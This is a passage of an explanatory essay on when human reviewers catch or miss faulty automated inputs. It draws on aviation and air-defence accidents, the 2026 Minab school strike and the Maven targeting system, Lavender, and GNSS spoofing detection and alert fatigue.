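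| Air France 447, 2009 | Blocked speed probes | Switched off the autopilot | About four minutes, sound attitude and power readings, confusing alerts | Harmed: the crew stalled a flyable aircraft and 228 died |
| Patriot, 2003 | For the Tornado, no friend-or-foe reply and broad criteria | Classified friendly aircraft as threats | About a minute for the Tornado, little outside information | Did not help: three died in two incidents |
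| USS Vincennes, 1988 | None found in the system's data | Recorded a climbing civilian aircraft | A few minutes under attack, correct data on board | Harmed: 290 died |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Reported five missiles | Minutes, ground radars, knowledge of strategy | Helped: Petrov reported a false alarm |

The two Lion Air flights make the best comparison because they involved the same aircraft, faulty sensor and software, and both crews could switch the motor off. The degree of automation therefore can't explain why one flight landed and the other crashed.

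A more likely explanation is how much attention the pilots could spare. On flight 043, the captain gave the controls early on to the colleague with good instruments, which left him free to watch what the aircraft was doing, and a third pilot was watching too. On flight 610, the captain flew and corrected the trim most of the time while the first officer read a checklist and answered a controller who kept sending new headings. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists weak manual flying, checklist work and communication among the contributing factors, and all three weaknesses had appeared in the pilots' earlier training. Chance must also have played some part, because nobody had planned for the third pilot to be there.

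The other cases fit the same explanation fairly well. Patriot crews had to approve some of the wrong shots, but they had only a minute and hardly any outside information, so their approval was a weak safeguard. Petrov had a little more time, a second set of sensors and a good understanding of the first. The Vincennes and Air France crews had sound evidence but could not interpret it under stress. Training seems to matter most in cases like these, when sound evidence is available but the situation is confusing.

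The design of the automation largely determined how much time and clear evidence the crews had, and this seems to have affected the outcome more than their formal right to intervene. MCAS used up the crews' time by undoing their corrections every few seconds. If it had acted only once, or had compared both sensors first, the crew of flight 610 would probably have survived despite their difficulties.

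### Why accidents can't give an error rate

Discretion worked in two of the seven cases in the table, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it works, because the cases are famous for how they ended. If faulty sensors affected 1,000 flights and pilots dealt with the problem on 990 of them, investigators would write ten accident reports, and someone who read only those reports would conclude that pilots never catch such faults.

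KNKT's report reproduces a Boeing list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stall warning shook the control column. Twenty-one returned to the airport, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and the crew's decision on the last one is unknown. On one of the flights that continued, the crew pulled a circuit breaker to stop the affected column shaking, intending to keep the warning on the other side working. These pilots seem to have coped, and few people outside the industry have heard of them.

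The list doesn't provide an error rate either. Thirty cases in 18 years across all Boeing models is probably a small part of the true number, and only one of these aircraft, the one on flight 043, had MCAS. KNKT examined that flight minute by minute because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If engineers in Jakarta had found the bad sensor overnight, the flight might have remained a short entry in a maintenance log, and the most instructive successful override in this group of cases would have gone unnoticed.

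Automation's successes are recorded even less often. When an Airbus stops a pilot from raising the nose too far, or Patriot correctly leaves a friendly aircraft alone, no investigator writes a report. Harmless wrong overrides, such as when a pilot switches off a working system and lands safely, are just as hard to count. Researchers need these missing cases to calculate the rates of both correct and wrong overrides.

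Petrov's decision is also limited as evidence for human judgment because the Soviet Union never faced a real American nuclear attack. Every alarm of one was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at the evidence would have been right every time.

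## What happens when military targeting relies on outdated or doubtful intelligence?

People who plan to bomb a building usually have far longer to check their information than Petrov or a Patriot crew had, because a building does not move. The extra time helps only if they use it to find out what the building is now. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. An American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

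The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis Just Security published in March, weapons experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use it. Reuters reported on 5 March that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recount in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and his administration had still not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg published an investigation in September.

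Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian authorities had earlier told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, a figure Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats. Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors air strikes, identified victims by name and family and recorded at least 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

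It is also unclear how many missiles hit the school compound. Just Security describes three, while Bloomberg's sources counted two. AP (2026) found from satellite images that the strikes hit at least five buildings. Iran's state media had announced at 10:15 that morning that schools would close, and some children were waiting for their parents when the missiles hit. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, and the second strike hit that room. Nobody has said publicly whether an American officer rechecked the target between strikes.

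### The building and its record

The building's history is the best established part of the case, because anyone can check it in commercial satellite images. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the building work ended in 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and posted on social media.

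The American account comes mostly from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note never reached commanders because the analyst had used a digital tool with no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. At least two American intelligence databases have never been linked to that official database.

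The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. A more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to replace it but is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Old entries were a familiar problem. In the mid-2010s, American target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

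In the hypothetical depot case, nobody told the people who kept the database that a clinic had moved in. In Minab, however, a US government employee had apparently found the change seven years before the strike. The evidence needed to correct the record was therefore available in pictures that anyone could buy and in another government computer system.

Several people may have had a chance to fix the entry. The Decoder reports that analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the Office of Sen. Tim Kaine complains in a letter that officials kept revalidating the school as a military target after the 2019 concern. If that is right, the reviews probably made matters worse, because an entry that has passed several checks looks better supported than one nobody has touched since 2013, even if each reviewer only confirmed what the last one had written.

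Accounts of the targeting error differ. In March, people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the military had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot, as Newser reports. If so, the error was partly mistaken identity, and a newer photograph might not have corrected it. The other accounts describe an outdated record that listed the school as part of the base. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target information, had labelled the school a military target when it passed its data to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war.

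The satellite photographs present a second puzzle. According to NDTV, the New York Times later reported that the planners' pictures dated from seven years earlier and did not show the school. But a picture from early 2019 should have shown it, since the walls and playground were there by 2018. The picture may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show the markings. The officials may also have looked at a good image and seen a military building because the label led them to expect one. Only in that last case would they have failed to use sound evidence, as people did in the laboratory experiments.

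### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

Centcom planned the first day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, which used to take eight or nine separate systems. It can then list targets by type, rank them by importance, and suggest which unit should attack and with what weapon. Maven has included Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since late 2024, although the Pentagon later barred Anthropic from supplying the military.

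The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war and the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. Planners therefore had a few days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, a job that normally takes much longer. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, they struck over 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average.

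It is unclear whether Maven put the school on the list or passed along an entry that was already there, but in either case the fault was in the input. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The New Indian Express, in its account of Bloomberg's findings, says that nothing published shows an AI system choosing to attack a school.

Maven could still have made the consequences worse by making such a long list possible. If 1% of entries are wrong, a staff that prepares 100 targets will attack one wrong building, and a staff that prepares 1,000 will attack ten. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the increase in wrong strikes. An army that adopts faster software without improving its records should expect more of them, even if its officers are as careful as before.

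The target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each caught 40% of wrong entries and their mistakes were independent, only about 8% of wrong entries would get past all five. But five reviewers who all start from the same database entry may catch hardly more than one of them would. A lawyer, for example, can judge whether it is lawful to attack a naval building but has no particular way of knowing that the building is a school.

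An automatic check might also have caught the change. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the day or two before the attack. A reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for a computer vision system to compare old and new satellite images of the site. The comparison would therefore have run only on targets that someone already doubted, and military experts told Semafor they did not know whether anyone had asked for one in this case.

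Just Security reports that the US military's own targeting manual requires current data and a review of all sources, so that officers do not simply accept a label already in a database. The laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Yet target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, is optional, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its Iranian targets beforehand, but nobody has established whether it also vetted them.

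Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until last year, told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* that targeters should treat the first image and the first intelligence file as only a starting point, then look for other sources and observe the site as close to the time of attack as possible. He also said that relying on outdated imagery was common. Both statements can be true if officers normally make up for old images by watching the site for a while, which they could hardly do for 1,000 sites at once.

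### The missing civilian-harm team

The Pentagon had employed people to ask who might be inside a target. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that began in 2022 and called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. About 200 people had worked on it, and former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the jobs had gone. An impeachment resolution against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, cited in Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026), accuses him of removing over 90% of such staff from the regional commands.

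The team at Centcom shrank from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign, so the team may have been slightly larger when the war began. Bloomberg's sources said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

A full team might well have found the school. If it had three 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent about 22 minutes on each, long enough to open a recent satellite picture and search a map for schools. One person would have had about two minutes per target. Unlike the other reviewers, the team's members also start by looking for civilians, and they do not need the database's label to do so.

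This is still a guess about one building. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year, but some of them had worked in it. A team of ten working in a hurry can also miss things, and a full team might have focused on targets in crowded cities and accepted an apparent naval facility without checking it.

### Did staff rely on Maven or set warnings aside?

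The fullest published accounts differ on why human review failed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on AI. Hindustan Times summarises the claim more precisely, saying they expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. When Maven did not flag the entry, they assumed it was sound. This is an omission error as Skitka defines it, the same kind her students made when they missed a red gauge because the computer gave no alert.

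Whether this was automation bias depends on what staff had good reason to believe. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven had never checked the age of records, the lack of a warning gave the officers no information about the school, and they would have relied on a safeguard that did not exist. If their training had led them to think Maven did check, the fault would lie more with the training than with excessive trust on their part.

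CNN's sources describe nearly the opposite failure. They said the targeting databases did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. According to Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, senior officials received messages that intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information in time.

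On this account, commanders had a correct warning and used their discretion to override it. More trust in the system would have saved the school. That would make the case a wrong override, although they overrode a warning about the data, not a recommendation about the target.

The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, while the analyst's note about the changed building was in the separate tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 records carried such a warning and that ten of those 500 buildings had since become civilian. Each building with a warning would then have a 2% chance of being civilian. A commander might accept that risk for one target, but one who accepts all 500 should expect to bomb about ten civilian buildings. This may have made the warnings easy to dismiss one by one, although the number of old records would have made them a stronger reason to delay.

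Investigators could test the two accounts against records that the military should have.

| Evidence | If staff relied on Maven | If commanders set warnings aside |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw beside the school's entry | No sign that the record was old | A warning about its age |
| Messages from the days before the strike | Staff assume that the software has checked the records | Somebody asks for a review and a commander declines |
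| Treatment of other old records | Staff recheck the ones that Maven questions and pass the rest | Commanders approve old and recent records alike |

The first line matters most because CNN's sources described warnings on some records, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the reviewers of the Minab target had one on their screens. The line also bears on a conflict between the accounts, since it is hard to understand why investigators found high confidence at every stage if everyone who handled the target saw a warning.

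Both accounts can be true of different people. Commanders might have waived the review of old records when they were drawing up the list, and the warnings might not have reached the imagery specialists and lawyers who saw the target later. Those reviewers would then have seen an entry with no warnings and received no alert from the system. Or a commander might have overridden the warnings partly because he expected Maven to catch the worst cases, in which case automation bias would have helped cause the wrong override.

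The reviewers may have believed the entry because it came from the DIA, as earlier officers believed paper files. This explanation is simpler because it requires no special trust in software. Just Security mentions a case from before Maven existed, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which American planners reportedly used an outdated map. Several former officials told Semafor that people were to blame for Minab too, because they had failed to keep the data current.

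The sources may also have their own interests. An intelligence official whose agency kept the database might prefer to stress that commanders ignored its warnings, while a targeting officer might prefer to say the software should have caught the problem. Either could be right, but agreement among several anonymous sources is weaker evidence than it seems if they all work in the same office.

### What the investigation has left unpublished

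For months, the military has had the records that would settle this. The Pentagon announced the formal investigation in March, a general from outside Centcom led it, and Centcom received his findings in April. Cohen's sources said Centcom then restricted the findings to a handful of officers, which kept the lessons from commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official gave a different reason for the delay, saying the failures went back years and needed further examination.

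Cohen also reports that the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual post-strike review. The first two stages, which assess whether a weapon hit its intended target, were complete within a week and showed that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, go back through all the satellite images and other intelligence. Three sources called its absence unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The US official said that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. The missing stage matters a good deal to the question of how the old entry survived, because it would have compared the record with everything else the government knew.

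In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said top officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still under way. Both houses of Congress were working on bills to force the report's release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, noted that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike.

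A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Just Security had been more doubtful in March, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It added that evidence of a specific warning to commanders could change that assessment. The warnings that CNN later described were about old records in general, so it is unclear whether they were specific enough.

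### How well Maven recognises objects

Another worry is that Maven may misread the images themselves. The most commonly quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' report on the data, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

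These numbers describe Maven before it included a large language model, and two more years of development may have changed its image recognition as well. No newer official figures seem to be public, so it is impossible to say how Maven compares with an analyst today. Even when they were current, the averages didn't show whether the system tended to miss objects or to mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher, and only the second kind of error creates a false target.

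If cloud cuts a targeting system's accuracy from 60% to 30%, the share of wrong outputs rises from 40% to 70%, and the officer may see no sign of the change on the display. An experimental Air Force targeting system tested around 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while showing a confidence of 90%. The general who described the test blamed the system's training data, which makes this a model error, and a reviewer could not have spotted it from the confidence score.

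None of this explains what happened at the school in Minab, a fixed building whose coordinates the military had held for years. Nobody has suggested that the software failed to detect it.

### Lavender

When an army targets individuals, reviewers often have much thinner evidence for identifying a person than they would for identifying a building, which was the task in Minab. The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

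By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population to score people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. After staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was correct in about 90% of cases, the army allowed officers to rely on it widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since Hamas's armed wing had no women.

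If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of the people named were not militants. Checking each person's sex would have removed only the women among them. Reviewers correctly overrode almost none of the errors involving men, so the error rate would have stayed near 10%. The check was also appealing because it was fast. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 in a little over 200 hours, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour per name.

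The 10% figure is uncertain. The officers said the army changed the score at which someone counted as a suspect, lowering it when commanders wanted more targets. A lower threshold includes more people with weak links to Hamas, so an error rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the rate at another. Some of the mistakes they described were familiar input faults, such as when a civilian shared a name and nickname with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

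The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described what the journalists called Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently before anyone could approve an attack. If so, a 10% error rate in the database would not mean a 10% error rate in the strikes, because the analysts would have removed many of the wrong names.

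The two sides disagree about how carefully analysts checked each name, which the army could measure by how many names they rejected. Analysts who really examined each person should have rejected a fair share, perhaps one in ten if the sample was right, while those who spent 20 seconds would have rejected hardly any. The military has not published the number. Six officers can describe what they and their colleagues did, but not necessarily how every unit worked, and written rules requiring independent checks are weak evidence that tired people followed them.

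A New York Times investigation of Israel's bombing, published in December 2024, found that the military had adopted an unproven way of finding targets with AI on a vast scale, which is hard to reconcile with the official denial. It also found that Israeli forces sometimes attacked several hours after they had last located the person they were targeting. Abraham's sources had also described bombs hitting a family home after the target had left it. In such cases the identification could be right and the strike still wrong, because a person's location goes out of date in hours, while the record of a building may stay accurate for years. Spending more time confirming the person's identity would only have made the location older.

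## Can faulty inputs be caught before a decision is made?

Automatic checks can catch many faulty inputs before anyone acts on them, but a stale record can pass every check that looks only at the record. The faults a check can catch depend on what it can compare the input with. The simplest checks need only the reading itself. Someone has to observe the actual situation again to find the faults that are hardest to detect.

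### Range and consistency checks

A range check rejects values that can't be true, such as a negative airspeed or a person aged 210. It takes almost no resources but catches only gross errors. A consistency check compares a value with other data that should agree with it. For example, software can compare a ship's reported position with a map of the coast.

That comparison would have exposed many of the errors at the start of the Iran war. Hunt (2026) reports in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that within 24 hours of the first strikes, ships' navigation systems showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships. Military forces had been jamming satellite navigation signals, which drowns them out, and spoofing them by broadcasting false signals that make a receiver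 calculate the wrong position or time.

A ship can't be at an airport, so these errors were obvious. A false signal that moved the ship two kilometres along its own shipping lane would have passed both checks.

### Redundant sensors and voting

Two sensors that measure the same thing can reveal a fault by disagreeing, but not which of them is wrong. The 737 MAX software lacked even this check because it acted on a single angle sensor. With three sensors, a computer can use what engineers call voting, taking the majority or the middle value so that one wild reading has no effect.

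Voting works well when sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time, two or more will be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. But if a shared cause, such as ice blocking every speed probe, makes all three wrong 0.5% of the time, the vote will be wrong at least that often. That is about 17 times the rate for independent failures, and adding more sensors of the same kind will not help.

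Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that many systems on an airliner rely on GPS, so one false GPS signal can affect the map, the clocks and the weather radar. Comparing the map with the clock adds no independent evidence if both take their data from GPS.

Mobile phone networks have the same problem. Many base stations must keep time to within 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and several often get their time from a single clock that receives satellite signals. If a false signal takes control of that clock, its stations all drift together, so a vote among them still gives the wrong time.

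In *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026), Sharma, Owens and Kiernan, engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson, propose using this agreement as a warning sign. They reason that a station drifting alone probably has a broken part. If several stations on one clock drift together while those on another clock stay steady, the fault probably lies in the shared clock or its signal. But they note that if two clocks on the same site receive the same false signal, all the stations drift together and comparing the two groups shows no difference. The network then needs a reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as an atomic clock running by itself.

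### The residual test

A prediction can take the place of a second sensor. In the residual test, a model predicts the next reading, and software judges the gap between the two by how large such gaps usually are:

d² = (reading − prediction)² ÷ expected variance

The software divides the squared gap by the variance, which is the average squared gap in normal operation, and flags the reading if the result, d², is above a threshold. The division is needed because a five-metre gap that is ordinary for a poor receiver would be alarming from a precise one.

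The threshold depends on how many false alarms people will accept. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) sets it using the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large squared random errors tend to be. For a single measurement and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) presents a detector for self-driving cars based on a gap of this kind. The detector compares the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance the car should have covered according to its motion sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motion sensors show a car covering 20 metres in a second, and that the gap normally has a variance of 4, so a typical gap is about 2 metres.

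| Distance by satellite | Gap | d² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 metres | 9 metres | 81 ÷ 4 = 20.25 | Flag |
| 23 metres | 3 metres | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | Pass |
| 21 metres | 1 metre | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | Pass |

The smallest gap this test would flag is just over 5 metres. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test that runs every second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to about 15 would cut that to roughly one every three hours, but the software would then flag only gaps of nearly 8 metres or more.

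### Slow drift

The last row of the table shows how an attacker can beat the test. If a false signal adds one metre of error every second, each reading looks normal, yet after five minutes the car's recorded position is 300 metres wrong. People may not notice false signals either. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fed false signals to a phone that was giving a driver directions. The driver ended up as much as a kilometre from the destination without realising anything was wrong.

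Adding up the gaps over time can expose a slow drift, because random errors tend to cancel out while a steady error accumulates. After 27 seconds, the drift in the example has added 27 metres to the total, and the total's expected variance has grown to 27 × 4 = 108, so d² is now 27² ÷ 108 = 6.75, just above the threshold. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) likewise argues that a detector must track weak inconsistencies as they build up, as well as look for sudden jumps.

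Sabir and colleagues' detector takes ten readings at a time and measures the size of the gap, how fast it is changing and whether that change is speeding up. On recordings of real driving, it missed 4.3% of the false readings and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the genuine ones. In one continuous recording with two attacks, it flagged each attack within four readings of its start, though two attacks are too few to show how quickly it usually responds.

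A drift can still go undetected if it is smaller than the steady error in whatever the test uses for comparison. If the car's wheel sensors read 5% low, that error alone creates a gap of about a metre per second, and an attacker can hide a drift of that size. By Sharma and colleagues' figures, a rubidium atomic clock may drift by about 864 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) a day, so comparing it with the satellite signal would not reveal a false signal that drifted more slowly than that. The comparison still slows an undetected attacker, who would need nearly two days at that rate to push a base station past its limit of 1.5 microseconds.

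Sharma and colleagues also simulated their method of comparing base stations, running 10,000 five-minute trials for each rate of drift. The last column of the table is the 1.5-microsecond limit divided by the rate of drift.

| Drift, nanoseconds per second | Caught within five minutes | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | About 4 hours |
| 0.2 | 61% | About 2 hours |
| 0.5 | 96% | 50 minutes |
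| 1.0 | 99.4% | 25 minutes |

The method did worst against the slowest drift, but that drift also leaves hours for a longer test that could find it. False alarms stayed below 1% per trial. These results assume low timing noise in the network. When the simulated noise tripled, detection at 0.5 nanoseconds per second fell from 96% to 52%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 4.8%. Real interference may also be less regular than the simulated interference.

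The comparison source can also be wrong. An aircraft's satellite position can be checked against its inertial reference system, which tracks motion without outside signals. But *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that this system accumulates errors of its own if the aircraft feeds false satellite positions into it. The gap between the satellite and inertial positions may then shrink even though both are wrong. Other methods use evidence that false satellite signals can't affect so easily. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) covers tests that compare a satellite position with signals from mobile base stations and wireless access points.

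A crew that detects a false satellite signal still needs another way to determine its position. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved the ground-based landing systems that pilots need when satellite navigation fails.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can give a confident answer about something quite unlike its training examples, such as a photograph taken in fog when it was trained only on photographs from clear days. A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new input is from the training examples and flags it if it is too far away. The calculation can be much like the residual test, except that it compares the input with the typical training example instead of the prediction.

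Such a detector finds unusual inputs, which may be genuine. Sabir and colleagues built a different kind of detector, but one of their experiments shows the difficulty. They ran their trained system without adjustment in a new location where trees partly blocked the sky. It still caught nearly every false signal, but it wrongly flagged 12.6% of the genuine readings, up from 0.9%. For four other models they trained for comparison, this error rate rose from about 1% to between 9% and 13%.

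The scores still separated false signals from genuine ones almost perfectly, so a new threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. But the team would have needed readings from the new location that they already knew were genuine to choose that threshold. An army that moves its software to a new country during a war may not have such readings.

A false input can also look familiar. A database of thousands of depots will contain many entries like the clinic's, with the same type of roof, the same traffic and the same official source.

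### Why a stale record passes

No test that reads only database entries can distinguish a correct entry from an outdated one with the same description, because it must give both the same result. For example, the entries for buildings in two towns might be identical except for their coordinates, each describing a long, flat-roofed military depot, even though the army still uses one building and the other is now a clinic.

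The clinic's entry would pass each of the checks described so far:

- Its coordinates are valid, and "depot" is a permitted category.
- Three other databases agree with it, because they copied it.
- The natural prediction for a building is that it will be the same as last year, and the entry is the same as last year, so the residual is zero.
- It closely resembles the other depots in the training data.

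The residual test works on a moving car because the car's position should change in step with its wheels. A database entry changes only when somebody edits it, so an entry that nobody has updated gets the best possible score even if it is out of date.

### Dates, sources and expiry

The date when somebody last observed a building gives the first sign that its record might be stale. Many databases instead store the date of the last edit or review. If each review resets that date, an entry like the one for the school in Minab can look recent even though nobody has checked what the building is now.

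Provenance is the history of a piece of information, including who observed it, how, and which records were copied from it. In the depot example, provenance would show that all four databases depend on one analyst's reading of an eight-year-old picture, but it would not show that the army had left.

Under an expiry rule, a record stops counting as valid after a set time. If 3% of military buildings change their use each year, about 22% of eight-year-old entries will be wrong (1 − 0.97⁸). An army that accepts at most a 5% chance of error would have to recheck each building after about 20 months.

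The 3% figure is invented, and an army would have to estimate the real one by revisiting a sample of sites. It should expect the figure to rise sharply in a war, when units leave their bases and civilians move into the buildings still standing. An expiry date based on the peacetime figure would then be far too late.

The label shown after the expiry date also matters. If the screen still shows "depot" with a small warning about age, the officer sees a definite label and only a vague reason to doubt it. If it shows "use unknown, last seen as a depot eight years ago", somebody has to find out what the building is before it can go on a target list.

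If 100,000 entries each had to be rechecked within 20 months, staff would have to make 60,000 checks a year. Staff would have less work if they rechecked an entry only when somebody proposed to act on it, but they would have to do those checks all at once, just when commanders want a long list of targets quickly.

Dates, provenance and expiry rules show where to look. Telling the two towns apart still takes fresh evidence from outside the record.

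### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 2% of 1,000 records are stale, a check that catches 90% of the stale ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 18 stale records and 98 current ones.

| | Stale | Still correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are right. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, staff will spend about 19 hours on them, more than 16 of those on records with nothing wrong. They soon learn that most flags are false. Dismissing a flag unread saves ten minutes and is correct five times out of six, so the habit is easy to form and rarely has visible consequences. If staff come to dismiss half the flags unread, they will miss 9 of the 18 stale records the check found, but the software's reported catch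 rate would still be 90%.

Something like this may be happening in cockpits. False satellite signals can trigger an airliner's ground proximity warning to pull up when the plane is at a safe height. According to Hunt, GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day, and one commercial pilot said that crews sometimes have to switch off terrain warnings to silence the false ones, which could also silence a real one. Ron Hay, president of an international federation of pilots' associations, said the warnings were becoming normal and feared that pilots would stop trusting them. The FAA has also warned that such mistrust can affect how crews respond to alerts, and that trust is hard to regain.

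This is testimony, and no experiment has measured how much more slowly these pilots react to a true warning. Hay said he had not experienced the interference himself and that passengers need not worry about their safety. Finnair's chief flight instructor called it a daily nuisance that pilots know how to manage. Pilots can often expect the interference because most of it happens in a few known regions, but someone reviewing database records has no similar clue about which flags to ignore.

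The same check becomes much more useful when faults are common. If a war makes 20% of the records stale, the check will raise 260 flags, and 180 of them (69%) will be correct. Staff who learned to ignore flags in peacetime may keep ignoring them, because the new flags look the same as the old ones.

A second check on the flagged records can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose software compares old and new satellite pictures of the 116 flagged sites, and also catches 90% of stale records and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. About 26 flags would remain, 16 of them correct, but about four stale records would be missed instead of two. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons, an assumption voting also relies on.

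Flags that are right only 16% of the time can still be useful. The reviewers in the earlier example, who corrected 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overrode 3% of its correct outputs, doubled the number of errors when they reviewed all 1,000 cases. If they reviewed only the 116 flagged cases, they would correct about 7 errors and add about 3, reducing the total from 20 to roughly 16. This works only if they keep taking each flag seriously.

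### Language models as checkers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models also miss things in predictable ways, although fatigue doesn't affect them and they could in principle check every flag and file equally thoroughly.

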